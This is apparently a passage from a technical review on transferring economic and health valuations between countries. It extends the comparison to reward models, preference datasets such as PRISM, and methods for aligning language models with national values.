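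A little algebra shows how an extra variable can make a transfer worse. Let D be the difference between the two populations' average values of some characteristic, such as age. Let b_source and b_target be the effect of one more unit of it on WTP in each population, and suppose that the populations are otherwise alike. Then:

- Error without the adjustment: −b_target × D
- Error with the adjustment: (b_source − b_target) × D

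The adjustment reduces the error only if the two effects have the same sign and the source effect is less than twice the target effect. Suppose each year of age lowers WTP by $0.30 in the source population, and the target population is ten years older. The analyst therefore subtracts $3. If age has the same effect in the target population, this removes the whole error. If each year of age lowers WTP by only $0.10 in the target population, the analyst should have subtracted $1, and the adjustment turns a $1 overestimate into a $2 underestimate. Income is fairly safe to adjust for, because richer people are usually willing to pay more. Experience of water restrictions fails the test for a transfer from Italy to Spain.

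The advice to use simple averages for similar populations and equations for dissimilar ones is sensible, but the evidence for using equations comes from one country, Lithuania. The simple average was off by 430 per cent there and the equation with income by 41 per cent. Avoiding the simple average's error for Lithuania was the equation's main benefit. In the same five-country test, the simple average was more accurate for Belgium, Denmark and Norway, and the equation did slightly better only for the United Kingdom.

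It is also odd that the equations did so badly among similar countries. If two populations have nearly the same characteristics, a linear equation should give nearly the same result as a simple average. But Bateman and colleagues used a nonlinear equation, because WTP can't fall below zero, and filled in each country's average characteristics. Using averages in a nonlinear equation can bias the result, as an earlier section explained. The researchers suspect that applying the equation to individuals would reduce the errors, so their test may understate how well function transfer can work.

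Their data also show how large a gap between countries can remain after adjusting for income. In an equation fitted to all five countries, Lithuania's WTP was €65 below Denmark's before they added income and €50 below afterwards. These figures are on the equation's own scale, which allows negative values. Norwegians and Britons had similar incomes, but Norwegians would pay an average of €42 for the smaller improvement and Britons €19.

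Some of this may come from how the researchers collected the answers. The surveys in Belgium, Denmark and Norway were online, while interviewers questioned people face to face in Lithuania and the United Kingdom, the two countries with the lowest WTP. An analyst who attributed the remaining gap to culture could be mistaking the effect of an interviewer for a cultural difference.

### Trading years of life instead of money

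WTP depends on people's budgets, so it is useful to look at values people express in something other than money. Health economists measure some values in years of life, often using the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The older version has three levels for each, giving 3⁵ = 243 possible health states, and the newer one has five, giving 5⁵ = 3,125.

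Many countries have a national value set, which gives every health state a number based on the preferences of the country's general population. Full health is 1, death is 0, and a state that people consider worse than death is negative. Researchers usually find these values with the time trade-off. If someone is indifferent between ten years in a state and seven years in full health, the value of the state is 7/10, or 0.7. Multiplying the value by the years spent in the state gives quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which health services compare with the cost of a treatment.

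Gerlinger, Bamber and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing the EQ-5D-5L utility index based on value sets of different countries*, compared six national value sets and found a median gap of 0.26 between the highest and lowest value for the same health state. The largest gap was for severe problems in all five areas, valued at −0.289 in the Netherlands and 0.353 in Uruguay. Ten years in that state are worse than dying now by the Dutch values, but worth about three and a half years of full health by the Uruguayan values. An AI advisor could therefore give opposite advice about a treatment that would prolong life in that state, depending on which values it had learned, though this is inferred from the value sets and not from testing a model.

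#### Borrowing another country's values

Countries without a value set commonly borrow one, often from a neighbour, but there are no settled criteria for choosing it (Sajjad, Versteegh and colleagues, 2023, *In search of a ‘pan-European value set’; application for EQ-5D-3L*). *A comparison of European, Polish, Slovenian and British EQ-5D-3L value sets* applied four sets to the same 2,421 people in Hungary. Their average health score was 0.598 with Slovenian values, 0.644 with British values, 0.661 with an older European set and 0.770 with Polish values. The averages differ partly because the Polish and British sets used the time trade-off, while the Slovenian and European sets used a visual scale on which people rate health states.

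*Choice and impact of EQ-5D-5L value set in cost-utility analyses* (Schouten, Frederix and colleagues, 2026) used two international clinical trials to examine how borrowing values affects decisions. In a trial of exercise for patients with advanced breast cancer, the choice of values changed which country's patients appeared healthiest. Switching from German values for everyone to each country's own values moved Polish patients from fifth of six countries to first, and Dutch patients from second to last.

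In the other trial, which compared two kinds of dialysis for kidney failure, the newer treatment cost €41,121 per QALY gained with Dutch values and €53,000 with Romanian values. A health service willing to pay €50,000 per QALY would accept the treatment with Dutch values and reject it with Romanian ones. Even so, the choice of values added less uncertainty than sampling error did. The estimated gain ranged from 0.045 to 0.058 QALYs across the national value sets, while its confidence interval with Dutch values alone ran from 0.014 to 0.102.

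These differences are not all cultural. The kidney patients' average score was 0.673 with the older British values and 0.753 with a new British set published in 2026. That gap, within one country, is 60 per cent of the gap between the highest and lowest national sets in the trial. Other countries have widely borrowed the older British values, which date from the 1990s and rely on methods that many researchers now consider flawed. *EQ-5D-5L value set for Norway* explains that Norway's interim values relied on the British ones.

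According to Sajjad and colleagues, Roudijk and colleagues (2019) tested the role of culture directly by comparing value sets from several countries, and found that national cultural values did not explain the differences. The test could have missed a real effect because the national studies also used different methods, which made the effects of culture hard to separate from those of method.

#### A pan-European value set

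Sajjad and colleagues pooled the value sets of twelve European countries to create one that countries without their own could use. They calculated each country's values for all 243 health states in the older questionnaire and fitted one equation to the resulting 2,916 values. The equation starts at 0.852 for any state short of full health and subtracts an amount for each problem. Moderate pain lowers the value by 0.083 and extreme pain by 0.348. Moderate difficulty with usual activities lowers it by 0.051, so a person with only those two moderate problems has a value of 0.718.

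Every country supplied the same 243 states, so the method in effect averages the twelve countries' value sets, with Slovenia counting as much as Germany. Weighting the countries by population changed the results little. It also gave more influence to the German set, which has unusually high values. Those may reflect problems with the original study, since newer German values are closer to those of other countries.

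The equation explains 78.5 per cent of the variation in the pooled values, but most of that variation is the difference between mild and severe illness. Its typical error is 0.151, equivalent to a year and a half of full health over ten years. Sajjad and colleagues measured this error on the same twelve countries they used to build the set. To learn how well the equation would work for a country without its own values, they would have to leave out each country in turn and predict its values from the other eleven.

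## Using one country's preference data to train a model for others

Leaving out each country in turn would also be a good way to test AI advisors. A developer would train a reward model on people in the other countries and check how well it predicts the choices of people in the one left out. Researchers have already collected data that could support this test, and one team has measured how much training on a country's own data improves on a general model. Economists' experience helps interpret these results because reward models and choice experiments are based on the same equation.

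### One equation for both methods

A reward model gives each answer a score, r. To train it, developers assume that the gap between two scores determines how likely people are to choose one answer over the other. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, use the standard formula, which comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Bradley and Terry:

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The probability that a person chooses one response over another depends only on the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. The higher-scoring response has a 73 per cent chance of being chosen if the difference is 1, and an 88 per cent chance if it is 2. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

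Economists usually analyse choice experiments with a logit model. They first write down the utility, V, of each option. For a plan to clean a river, it could be:

V = b × quality − c × cost

The probability of choosing plan A over plan B is then:

P(A over B) = e^(s × V(A)) / (e^(s × V(A)) + e^(s × V(B)))

The scale, s, describes how consistently people choose the option with the higher utility. When s is close to zero, they choose almost at random, and when it is large, they nearly always choose that option. If r = s × V, the two formulas are identical. The economist estimates a separate weight for each feature, while a reward model computes its score from the whole text of an answer and has no such weights to inspect.

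Choices alone can't separate s from the weights, because the data reveal only the products s × b and s × c. Suppose that these are 0.8 and 0.04 in one country and 0.4 and 0.02 in another. People in the second country may care half as much about both quality and money, or they may choose less consistently. For WTP it makes no difference, because the scale cancels out:

WTP = (s × b) / (s × c) = b / c

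WTP for one unit of quality is $20 in both countries.

A reward model has no price coefficient to divide by, so developers can't compare the sizes of rewards between populations. If the gap between two answers is 2 in a model trained on one country and 1 in a model trained on another, people in the first country may have stronger preferences, may have answered more carefully, or may agree more with one another. A model learns a gap of about 0.85 whether 70 per cent of people always prefer answer A and the rest always prefer B, or each person picks A 70 per cent of the time. Developers can still compare which answers two populations prefer, and how often.

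For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate answers on a sliding scale. They later suggested that asking how much money people would pay for an answer might have made the ratings more comparable between people. Using prices would also bring back the effect of income.

### Who made the comparisons

PRISM has 1,500 participants, who were born in 75 countries but lived in 38. Of these participants, 42 per cent were born in the United States or the United Kingdom, and 48 per cent lived in one of the two. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, cite this skew as one reason to build training data from national value surveys instead. No participant lived in India, China, Nigeria or Brazil. All were online workers who had registered as fluent in English.

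Participants talked to AI models about subjects they chose, including some that people in their country disagree about. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded the rating as a number from 1 to 100.

The models' rankings differed between regions. Compared with the overall ranking, Mistral-7B rose seven places among participants from Africa, and Llama-7B fell seven places among those from Asia. But the dataset has only 118 people born in Africa and 60 born in Asia, and Kirk and colleagues found that even random groups of 100 people produce very noisy rankings. Some of the regional differences may therefore be due to chance.

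Kirk and colleagues also ran something close to a transfer test within the United States. They had groups of 100 people each choose a favourite model, then measured how much other people liked it. Models chosen by groups of men tended to suit the wider population less well than models chosen by representative groups. Models chosen by groups of white people seemed to suit the population as a whole slightly better but suited non-white people worse, so a model can do well on average and still transfer badly to a minority.

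A second dataset, Community Alignment, covers more people but fewer countries. Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected it in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025).

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Share not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
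| People per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

#### Differences within and between countries

Before collecting the dataset, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, a nationally representative sample of 3,000 from each of the five countries. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as one for travel tips, with four possible answers to each. Three expressed opposing values or a balance between them, and the fourth was the default answer of the AI model Llama 3.3.

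Most of the requests concerned two dimensions that explain much of the variation between countries in the World Values Survey. One contrasts "traditional" values (religion and authority) with "secular-rational" values (reason and individual choice). The other contrasts "survival" values (economic and physical security) with "self-expression" values (autonomy and diversity). Preferences varied widely within each of the five countries, but the spread looked much the same in all of them.

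This is encouraging for transfer, but the evidence has two weaknesses. The World Values Survey asks about subjects such as God and abortion, on which countries may differ more than they do on travel tips. The main analysis also left out every case in which someone chose the default answer. Americans chose it 61 per cent of the time, Italians 53, the French 51, Brazilians 45 and Indians 35. The analysis therefore covers 39 per cent of American choices and 65 per cent of Indian ones, and it excludes the clearest difference between the countries. The cause of that difference is unknown, but it could be values, tone or the translation of the default answer, which was originally in English.

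#### Values missing from the answers

A reward model can learn only from differences between the answers people see. Zhang and colleagues gave their 60 requests to 21 AI models, and nearly all the English answers leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. When they sampled four answers at a time, only 15 per cent of the sets contained an answer that expressed traditional values, and 30 per cent contained one that expressed survival values.

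They then checked whether a model could learn these values from PRISM's answers. An AI judge picked the answer in each set that best expressed a given value, and the researchers trained models on its choices. The trained models expressed the value hardly more than the originals did. The researchers then repeated the training with sets of four answers that a single model had written to represent diverse values. These trained models beat the originals in about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. So a reward model can learn little about these two dimensions from PRISM, even if the countries in it differ on them. Community Alignment uses the more varied kind of set.

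### Training on a country's own data

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) used PRISM to train separate reward models for seven countries. The researchers started from OpenAssistant's reward model, a small general model trained on broad preference data. For each country, they trained it on 85 per cent of the participants and tested it on the other 15 per cent. The table gives the share of test pairs in which the model scored the participant's preferred answer higher. The last column is for the researchers' own method, which filters and weights the local data.

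| Country | General model | After local training | Change in points | Filtered and weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 54.5% | 60.0% | +5.5 | 59.9% |
| South Africa | 64.1% | 61.8% | −2.3 | 64.2% |
| New Zealand | 56.6% | 62.6% | +6.0 | 62.3% |
| Australia | 59.6% | 59.9% | +0.3 | 60.3% |
| Mexico | 51.6% | 60.9% | +9.3 | 63.4% |
| Israel | 63.0% | 66.0% | +2.9 | 67.8% |
| Canada | 60.4% | 63.6% | +3.2 | 66.1% |
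| Average | 58.6% | 62.1% | +3.6 | 63.4% |

The results for single countries are uncertain. The reported percentages imply that the Mexican test had only 122 pairs. Local training corrected about 20 of the general model's mistakes there and introduced about 9 new ones, so the gain of 9.3 points comes from about 11 pairs. If the pairs were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 1 to 18 points. The true interval is wider because only about ten people supplied the pairs. South Africa's loss is about 6 pairs out of 281, which could easily be chance. Oh and colleagues' margins don't capture this uncertainty, since they come from repeating the training three times with the data in a different order. The average gain is more certain because it draws on roughly 2,300 pairs.

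#### Filtering and weighting

Many of a country's preferences are ones that people share everywhere, such as preferring a helpful answer to a garbled one. Oh and colleagues wanted to concentrate on the rest, so they used the general model to sort the local data in two steps:

1. **Filtering.** They kept a pair only if the general model gave the participant's choice a probability below some threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, 58 per cent of the data remained.
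2. **Weighting.** They reduced the influence of pairs in which the general model strongly disagreed with the participant.

If g is the general model's score, the weight of a pair is:

Weight = min(1, e^((g(chosen) − g(rejected)) / β))

The constant β controls how quickly the weight falls. For example, a Canadian preferred an answer that declined to judge whether Nietzsche was wrong, while the general model scored the rejected answer 1.4 points higher. With β = 1, the weight of this pair is e^−1.4, or about 0.25.

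Filtering alone reduced average accuracy to 46.9 per cent, worse than guessing. With a threshold of 0.5, the training data contained only pairs on which the general model was wrong, so the new model learned to contradict it. Combining the two steps at the better settings raised accuracy to 63.4 per cent, 1.3 points above ordinary local training. In a separate check, the researchers replaced the filtered pairs with a random selection of the same size and got 60.3 per cent instead of 63.7, so the choice of pairs mattered. They do not describe any separate data for choosing the threshold and β. If they picked the settings that did best on the test pairs, the final figure is slightly too high.

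The weighting treats strong disagreement with the general model as more likely to be a mistake than a cultural difference. Some disagreements surely are mistakes, as when a participant preferred an answer about cheesecake that turned into computer code partway through. But a population with very different values would also disagree strongly, and the weighting would pull that population's reward model back towards the general one. Robinson and colleagues took a similar risk when they dropped VSL estimates that looked implausible.

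#### A second test with opinion surveys

Oh and colleagues also gave their models multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys. They compared the models' scores for the options with the share of people in each country who chose them, on a scale where 100 means a perfect match. The average for four countries rose from 83.0 to 89.7. They included only countries where their method had already done best on PRISM, which makes the average look better than it would for all seven.

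The scale problem may also affect this result. Researchers must convert scores into percentages before comparing them with public opinion, and the usual conversion depends on the size of the gaps between them. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 become 87, 12 and 2 per cent. Halving the scores keeps the options in the same order but gives 67, 24 and 9 per cent, which is closer to a public split of 60, 25 and 15. The models for Chile, Mexico and Canada all gained about 9 points, but training may have shrunk the gaps in all three instead of teaching each model its own country's opinions.

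### What else local data teaches

The gain from local training combines two effects, because a reward model trained on the Mexican data learns both what Mexicans prefer and what PRISM conversations are like. The answers in PRISM are short, they come from 21 models, and many deal with controversial subjects. Kirk and colleagues found that participants gave higher ratings to longer answers and to those ending in a question, and lower ratings to refusals. A general model could learn these patterns from PRISM participants in any country.

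The missing control is a reward model trained on the same amount of PRISM data from other countries. With it, the gain would split into two parts:

Total gain = (other countries' data − general model) + (local data − other countries' data)

Each term is the model's accuracy on the target country's test pairs. The first bracket measures the gain from training on any PRISM data, and only the second measures the gain specific to the country. If training on other countries' data gave 61.5 per cent, then 2.9 of the 3.6 points would come from familiarity with PRISM and about 0.6 from national preferences. Oh and colleagues left out the British and American data because they took it to represent majority opinion. That data would be the natural source for a transfer test, since it covers nearly half of the participants.

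Oh and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger general model, the Tülu 3 reward model, which had an average accuracy of 62.6 per cent before any local training. Training on local data raised this by only 0.3 points. Mexico's gain was 0.6 points, compared with 9.3 for the weaker model. Much of what the weaker model learned from local data may therefore have been general knowledge about good answers. The larger model may also have been harder to retrain on so few examples.

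For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) had native speakers rate how culturally appropriate AI models' answers were. The 3,490 questions were mostly about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. Training on these ratings raised Gemma2-9B's average score from 6.5 to 6.9 out of 10 for Chinese questions, from 5.3 to 5.8 for Arabic and from 5.1 to 5.3 for Japanese. Mistral-7B, a weaker model, barely improved on Chinese or Japanese questions. The native speakers' ratings worked better than general preference datasets 3 to 17 times as large.

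The general datasets, though, contained different questions as well as different people's judgements. To separate the two effects, Guo and colleagues would have needed foreigners to rate the same answers. They did find that adding questions about foreign cultures improved answers about the local one, from 4.7 to 4.9 for Chinese and from 3.0 to 3.5 for Arabic. This does not show that one population's preferences transfer to another, because "foreign" refers to the subject of the questions, not to the people who judged the answers. Many of the questions also concern customs and facts that a native speaker knows, which may explain why the annotators agreed so closely, with a coefficient of 0.84 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. People may agree much less about how to trade money against safety.

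*WorldPM* comes closer in design, although its populations are websites instead of countries. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on votes from Stack Exchange, Reddit or Quora, or on paid annotators' judgements, and tested each model on the other sources. Stack Exchange data transferred best of the three forums. Even a model trained only on its mathematics board predicted users' choices between chatbot answers with 62.9 per cent accuracy, against 62.8 per cent for one trained on the whole site. Much of what a reward model learns is therefore not specific to the people who supplied the data. But when the researchers scaled training up to 15 million comparisons, performance improved on tests with correct answers and showed no clear trend on tests of subjective preference. Collecting more data from the same population may thus do little to help a model predict the preferences of people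 with different tastes.

### Why 62 per cent accuracy is not a 38 per cent error

Transfer error measures how far a borrowed value is from the local one, while accuracy measures only how often a model puts two answers in the right order. A reward model could order every pair correctly even if the gaps between its scores were all ten times too large. Its accuracy could also be much lower because of near-ties that hardly matter to anyone. One Chilean in Oh and colleagues' data rated two answers 94 and 93, and that pair affects accuracy as much as one rated 100 and 1.

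The ends of the scale also differ. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50 per cent, and no model of a whole country can reach 100 per cent if its people disagree. If 70 per cent of people prefer answer A in every pair, a model that always picks A is right 70 per cent of the time, and no model that treats everyone alike can do better. The share of the possible improvement over guessing is:

(accuracy − 50) / (ceiling − 50)

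If the ceiling is 70 per cent, the general model in Oh and colleagues' study achieved 43 per cent of the possible improvement, and local training raised this to about 61 per cent. If the ceiling is 90 per cent, the figures are 21 and 30 per cent. Nobody can say which ceiling is closer to the true one, because nearly every PRISM prompt has only one participant.

Researchers could estimate the ceiling on a model's accuracy from how often people from the same country agree. Two randomly chosen people agree on a pair of answers with probability p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share who prefer the more popular answer. For p = 0.7 they agree 58 per cent of the time, which understates the ceiling of 70 per cent. If p varies from pair to pair and the average agreement rate is A, the ceiling lies between A and (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2. An average agreement rate of 58 per cent puts it between 58 and 70 per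 cent. Community Alignment has at least ten people's choices for each of 2,582 prompts, enough to estimate p directly for each pair instead of relying on this range.

### A test that holds out each country

A proper test would apply the economists' method to reward models. Zhang and colleagues' survey would be a good starting point, because people in all five countries chose between nearly the same translated answers. The test could run as follows:

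1. **Hold out one country** and train a reward model on the other four. Training on one country at a time as well would give 20 transfers between pairs of countries.
2. **Train a local model** on the same number of comparisons from the held-out country, using people who don't appear in the test.
3. **Test both models on the same local choices**, alongside the general model and one that receives only the country's name.
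4. **Estimate the ceiling** from repeated judgements of the same pairs.
5. **Repeat for every country** and report each result separately. Brouwer and colleagues found that pooled data predicted Spanish values well and Italian ones badly, which an average would have hidden.

The loss from transfer is the local model's accuracy minus that of the model trained elsewhere. Measuring it takes far more data than Oh and colleagues had for any one country. In their Mexican test, the general model or the local model, but not both, was right on about 24 per cent of pairs. At that rate, estimating the difference in accuracy to within 2 percentage points would take about 2,400 independent pairs, roughly 20 times as many as they had. Researchers should also calculate the margin of error by resampling people instead of pairs, because one person's choices resemble each other.

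Even this test would not produce a transfer error in the economists' sense, because some of the answers would have to contain prices. Evaluators in each country could compare advice to buy the same safety feature at several different prices, for a buyer with an income like their own. Researchers could then calculate willingness to pay from the rewards, as in a choice experiment, and compare it with the local figure.

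## Steering a model with country labels and national surveys

Testing a reward model country by country takes more local comparisons than anyone has collected for most of the world. An easier adjustment is to tell an existing model which country the user lives in and have it infer what should change. This is function transfer in which country is the only characteristic and the model's associations replace an estimated effect. Developers can check those associations against national value surveys, which ask samples of people in many countries the same questions, and can also use the surveys as training data.

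### What a country's name does to the answers

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built an early test of this kind in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys, with the share of respondents in each country who chose each option. They put the questions to an Anthropic model trained mostly on English text and on the judgements of North Americans, then compared the probability the model gave each option with the national percentages.

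When the prompt contained only the question, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the answers most similar to those of speakers of these languages. The answers became most similar to a particular country's when the prompt asked how someone from that country would respond.

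The adjustment could still be far too large. About 31 per cent of Russians, and about the same share of Americans, called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8 per cent by default and 73.9 per cent when the prompt named Russia, so naming the country replaced an underestimate with a larger overestimate. Durmus and colleagues suggest that the model had learned superficial associations with some countries, such as one between Russia and conservative views on sex.

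Models can also adjust too little. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared models' answers with national scores on six cultural dimensions. The answers for all countries were close together and near the middle of the scale on nearly every dimension, while the real scores differed markedly.

An ordinary regression can be better than a language model at estimating how much each characteristic matters. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) tested how well four models could predict the life satisfaction of people in 64 countries from their World Values Survey answers. The models' predictions reflected the links between satisfaction and income, education, health and a feeling of freedom, but a regression predicted satisfaction more accurately. The regression had the advantage of being fitted to other people's answers to the same survey. Economists have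 the same advantage when they estimate a transfer function from survey data.

### Predicting a country's values without applying them

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested whether it matters how a prompt mentions the country. They gave four models 101 questions based on the World Values Survey, in 13 pairs of language and country, such as Arabic for Egypt and Spanish for Mexico. Each question came with one of four prompts, all in the local language:

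- **Language only:** the question, with no country.
- **User's country:** "I am from Egypt", then the question.
- **Persona:** an instruction to answer as if from Egypt.
- **Forecast:** a request to predict how someone from Egypt would answer.

The researchers measured the distance between the model's answer and the answers of people in that country, on a scale from 0 to 1. For options with a natural order, such as "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", they used the Wasserstein distance. With a single model answer, this is the average number of steps between that answer and people's answers, divided by the number of steps on the whole scale. For options without an order, the distance is the share of people who chose something else. The starting point was the model's answer to the English question with no country, so the share of the gap that a prompt closes is:

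Gap closed = (starting distance − distance with the prompt) / starting distance

The table shows this share, calculated from the average distances that Wedgwood and colleagues report. A negative figure means the prompt moved the answers away from the national ones.

| Model | Language only | User's country | Persona | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −1% | 2% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
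| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 10% | 16% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | −11% | −2% | 6% | 11% |

GPT-5.4 can evidently predict national values that it doesn't apply when given only the user's country. The country did affect its answers, which moved by an average of 0.166 from the English ones but ended up only 0.007 closer to the national answers. Much of that movement may come from translation, since changing the language alone moved the answers by 0.137.

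Adding the user's country to a prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will weigh money, safety or family as people there do, even if it could describe their priorities when asked. One remedy might be to request a forecast of those priorities first and then give it to the advisor, though Wedgwood and colleagues did not test this.

Their test also differs from real advice. The English version of every prompt instructed the model, if unsure, to choose the option that "best matches your view". A model could state its own view to an Egyptian user and still respect Egyptian priorities when advising the same user. The contrast between knowing and applying also did not appear in every model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no better at forecasting than when it simply knew the user's country.

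#### Why a perfect forecast would leave a gap

The study has 21,008 answers, one for each combination of question, country, prompt and model (101 × 13 × 4 × 4). Each distance therefore compares a single answer with a whole population's answers, and can be zero only if everyone in the country gives the same answer.

Suppose that 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of people choose the four options on an ordered scale. Each step is a third of the scale, so the distances for the first two options are:

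- **Option 1:** (0.3 × 1/3) + (0.2 × 2/3) + (0.1 × 1) = 0.33
- **Option 2:** (0.4 × 1/3) + (0.2 × 1/3) + (0.1 × 2/3) = 0.27

The other two options are further away, so no answer can get below 0.27. Option 1 is the most common answer, but a model gets a worse score for correctly predicting it than for picking option 2.

GPT-5.4's average distance was 0.343 before the forecast prompt and 0.270 after it. If the lowest possible average for single answers were 0.20, the forecast prompt would have closed about half of the gap that they could close, and naming the user's country about 5 per cent. The true minimum is unknown, but whatever it is, the forecast prompt reduced the distance roughly ten times as much as naming the country did. Researchers could avoid having to estimate this minimum by asking models for the percentage of people who would choose each option.

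#### Where forecasts helped most

Forecasts helped most with countries whose values differ most from those of the English-speaking world, including Jordan, Egypt, India and China. They helped GPT-5.4 only slightly with Britain, Canada and the United States, and moved Qwen3-235B's answers further from all three. Bateman and colleagues' adjustment for income likewise helped mainly with Lithuania, the poorest country in their surveys.

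Results also varied by subject. All four models improved clearly on religion. Gains were also large on questions that trade off freedom against security and the environment against economic growth. Results were much weaker for trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 overestimated Indians' trust relative to the world average and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents reported. This could matter for advice on public programmes, since trust in the authorities can affect willingness to pay.

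Models built for a particular language did not solve the problem. Jais-2-8B's Arabic forecasts moved away from the national answers, while those of all four general models moved towards them. Airavata, a Hindi model, roughly matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 on India but was well behind GPT-5.4 and Gemini. Jais-2-8B's small size may explain some of this.

### Turning survey answers into training data

Instead of relying on what a model already associates with a country, developers can train it on what people there told a survey. Agarwal and colleagues did this to create PLURAL. They started with the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries, and processed the answers in four steps:

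1. **Select questions.** They sorted the survey into 59 groups of related questions and kept 41 that concern how people ought to behave or what is worth pursuing. They dropped those about facts or personal habits, such as whether elections are fair.
2. **Select people.** They drew 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching the country's mix of sex, age and education.
3. **Write scenarios.** For each person and group of questions, a language model wrote five requests for advice that the person might make. Each came with one answer in line with the person's survey responses and one opposed to them.
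4. **Expand the answers.** A second prompt turned both into longer, more natural advice.

The researchers report about 500,000 comparisons, although 2,000 people, 41 groups and five scenarios multiply to 410,000. To check that converting the survey answers into text had kept the differences between countries, they had a simple classifier predict which of five countries each person came from. It was right 89 per cent of the time with the original answers and 78 per cent with the generated text, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

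#### The test against GLOBE scores

Agarwal and colleagues then trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, for each of five countries: India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They tested the copies on 900 everyday dilemmas based on the nine GLOBE dimensions, which Hynes and colleagues had used to build their cultural index. One dilemma might be whether to pay bonuses by merit or equally. An AI judge rated each answer from 1 to 7, and the researchers compared the average for each dimension with the country's GLOBE score.

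Training reduced the average error by between 15.7 per cent for Japan and 27.7 per cent for India, compared with the original model. Naming the country in the prompt reduced it by 1.4 to 6.3 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Adding the country's GLOBE scores to the prompt did not reliably help either, although the test used those scores. The survey answers also mattered. In a separate comparison for India, training on scenarios based on invented personas cut the error by 7.0 per cent, compared with 18.1 per cent for the same amount of PLURAL data.

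It is less clear how much of this improvement is specific to each country. The five trained models ended up close together and preserved only about 18 per cent of the variation between the countries' real profiles. Training could have moved all five in roughly the same direction, which happened to bring each nearer to its target. Scoring each model against the other countries' profiles, such as the Indian model against Japan's, would show whether local data is better than foreign data. A simpler training method, which imitates the preferred answers without comparing them with the rejected ones, preserved 30 per cent of the variation.

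The synthetic data also has weaknesses. Respondents never saw the scenarios, so a language model inferred what their survey answers implied for each dilemma. Its instructions were to take sides and argue strongly, which could turn someone's mild agreement into firm advice. GPT-5 Mini wrote part of the data and also served as the judge, so its ratings may have been biased towards its own style of answer. Those ratings agreed closely with those of two stronger models, but Agarwal and colleagues did not compare them with human ratings. The GLOBE scores come from middle managers, not the general population.

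#### What people in three countries thought

Agarwal and colleagues also recruited 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan to compare pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. The evaluators preferred the PLURAL model to the original with an estimated probability of 72 per cent in India, 71 per cent in Japan and 58 per cent in Brazil. The Brazilian result could be due to chance. They preferred PLURAL to a model trained on Community Alignment, the dataset of real people's choices described in the previous section, with an estimated probability of 62 per cent in India and 52 per cent in Brazil.

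These percentages probably overstate the difference users would notice, because the researchers chose the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' automated scores differed most. Evaluators also judged which answer was more typical of values commonly held in their country, not which they would want. A young Indian might recognise advice to obey one's parents as typically Indian and still reject it.

### Whether surveys can measure a model's values

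All these results depend on a model's answers reflecting something stable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that they often don't. They gave five models 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and changed only the layout, by reversing the order of the options or asking for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the answers of 15 countries on a scale from 0 to 1.

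They also asked the models to answer as people from each country would. With a prompt from earlier research, the models' answers were on average about six times as far from the national answers as the countries were from one another. With a prompt that software optimised using half of the human data, the answers were still about twice as far. By this measure, using another country's survey results would have been more accurate than asking the model.

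Part of that distance may arise because the researchers appear to have compared single answers with national averages. If a country's average is 0.5 on a four-point scale from 0 to 1, the nearest option is 0.17 away, which is more than the typical difference between countries. Even a model with perfect information about the country could therefore seem a worse match than a neighbouring country. This does not explain why changes in layout affected the results, when they should have had no effect. Khan and colleagues say that their work does not show such evaluations to be fundamentally invalid, and that models' values may be stable in some circumstances.

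People's survey answers also depend on framing and question order. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) acknowledges this but argues that a model's answers should not change drastically when the question's meaning stays the same.

Decisions may be more stable than questionnaire answers. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), models' scores on a values questionnaire typically varied by 9.3 per cent when the prompts were reworded, while their decisions about realistic scenarios varied by only 2.5 per cent. This is encouraging for AI advisors, but rewording is a mild test. Khan and colleagues had models choose between job applicants' cover letters that expressed different cultural values. Asking the models for reasons before the rating moved their preference between long-term and short-term outlooks by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1.

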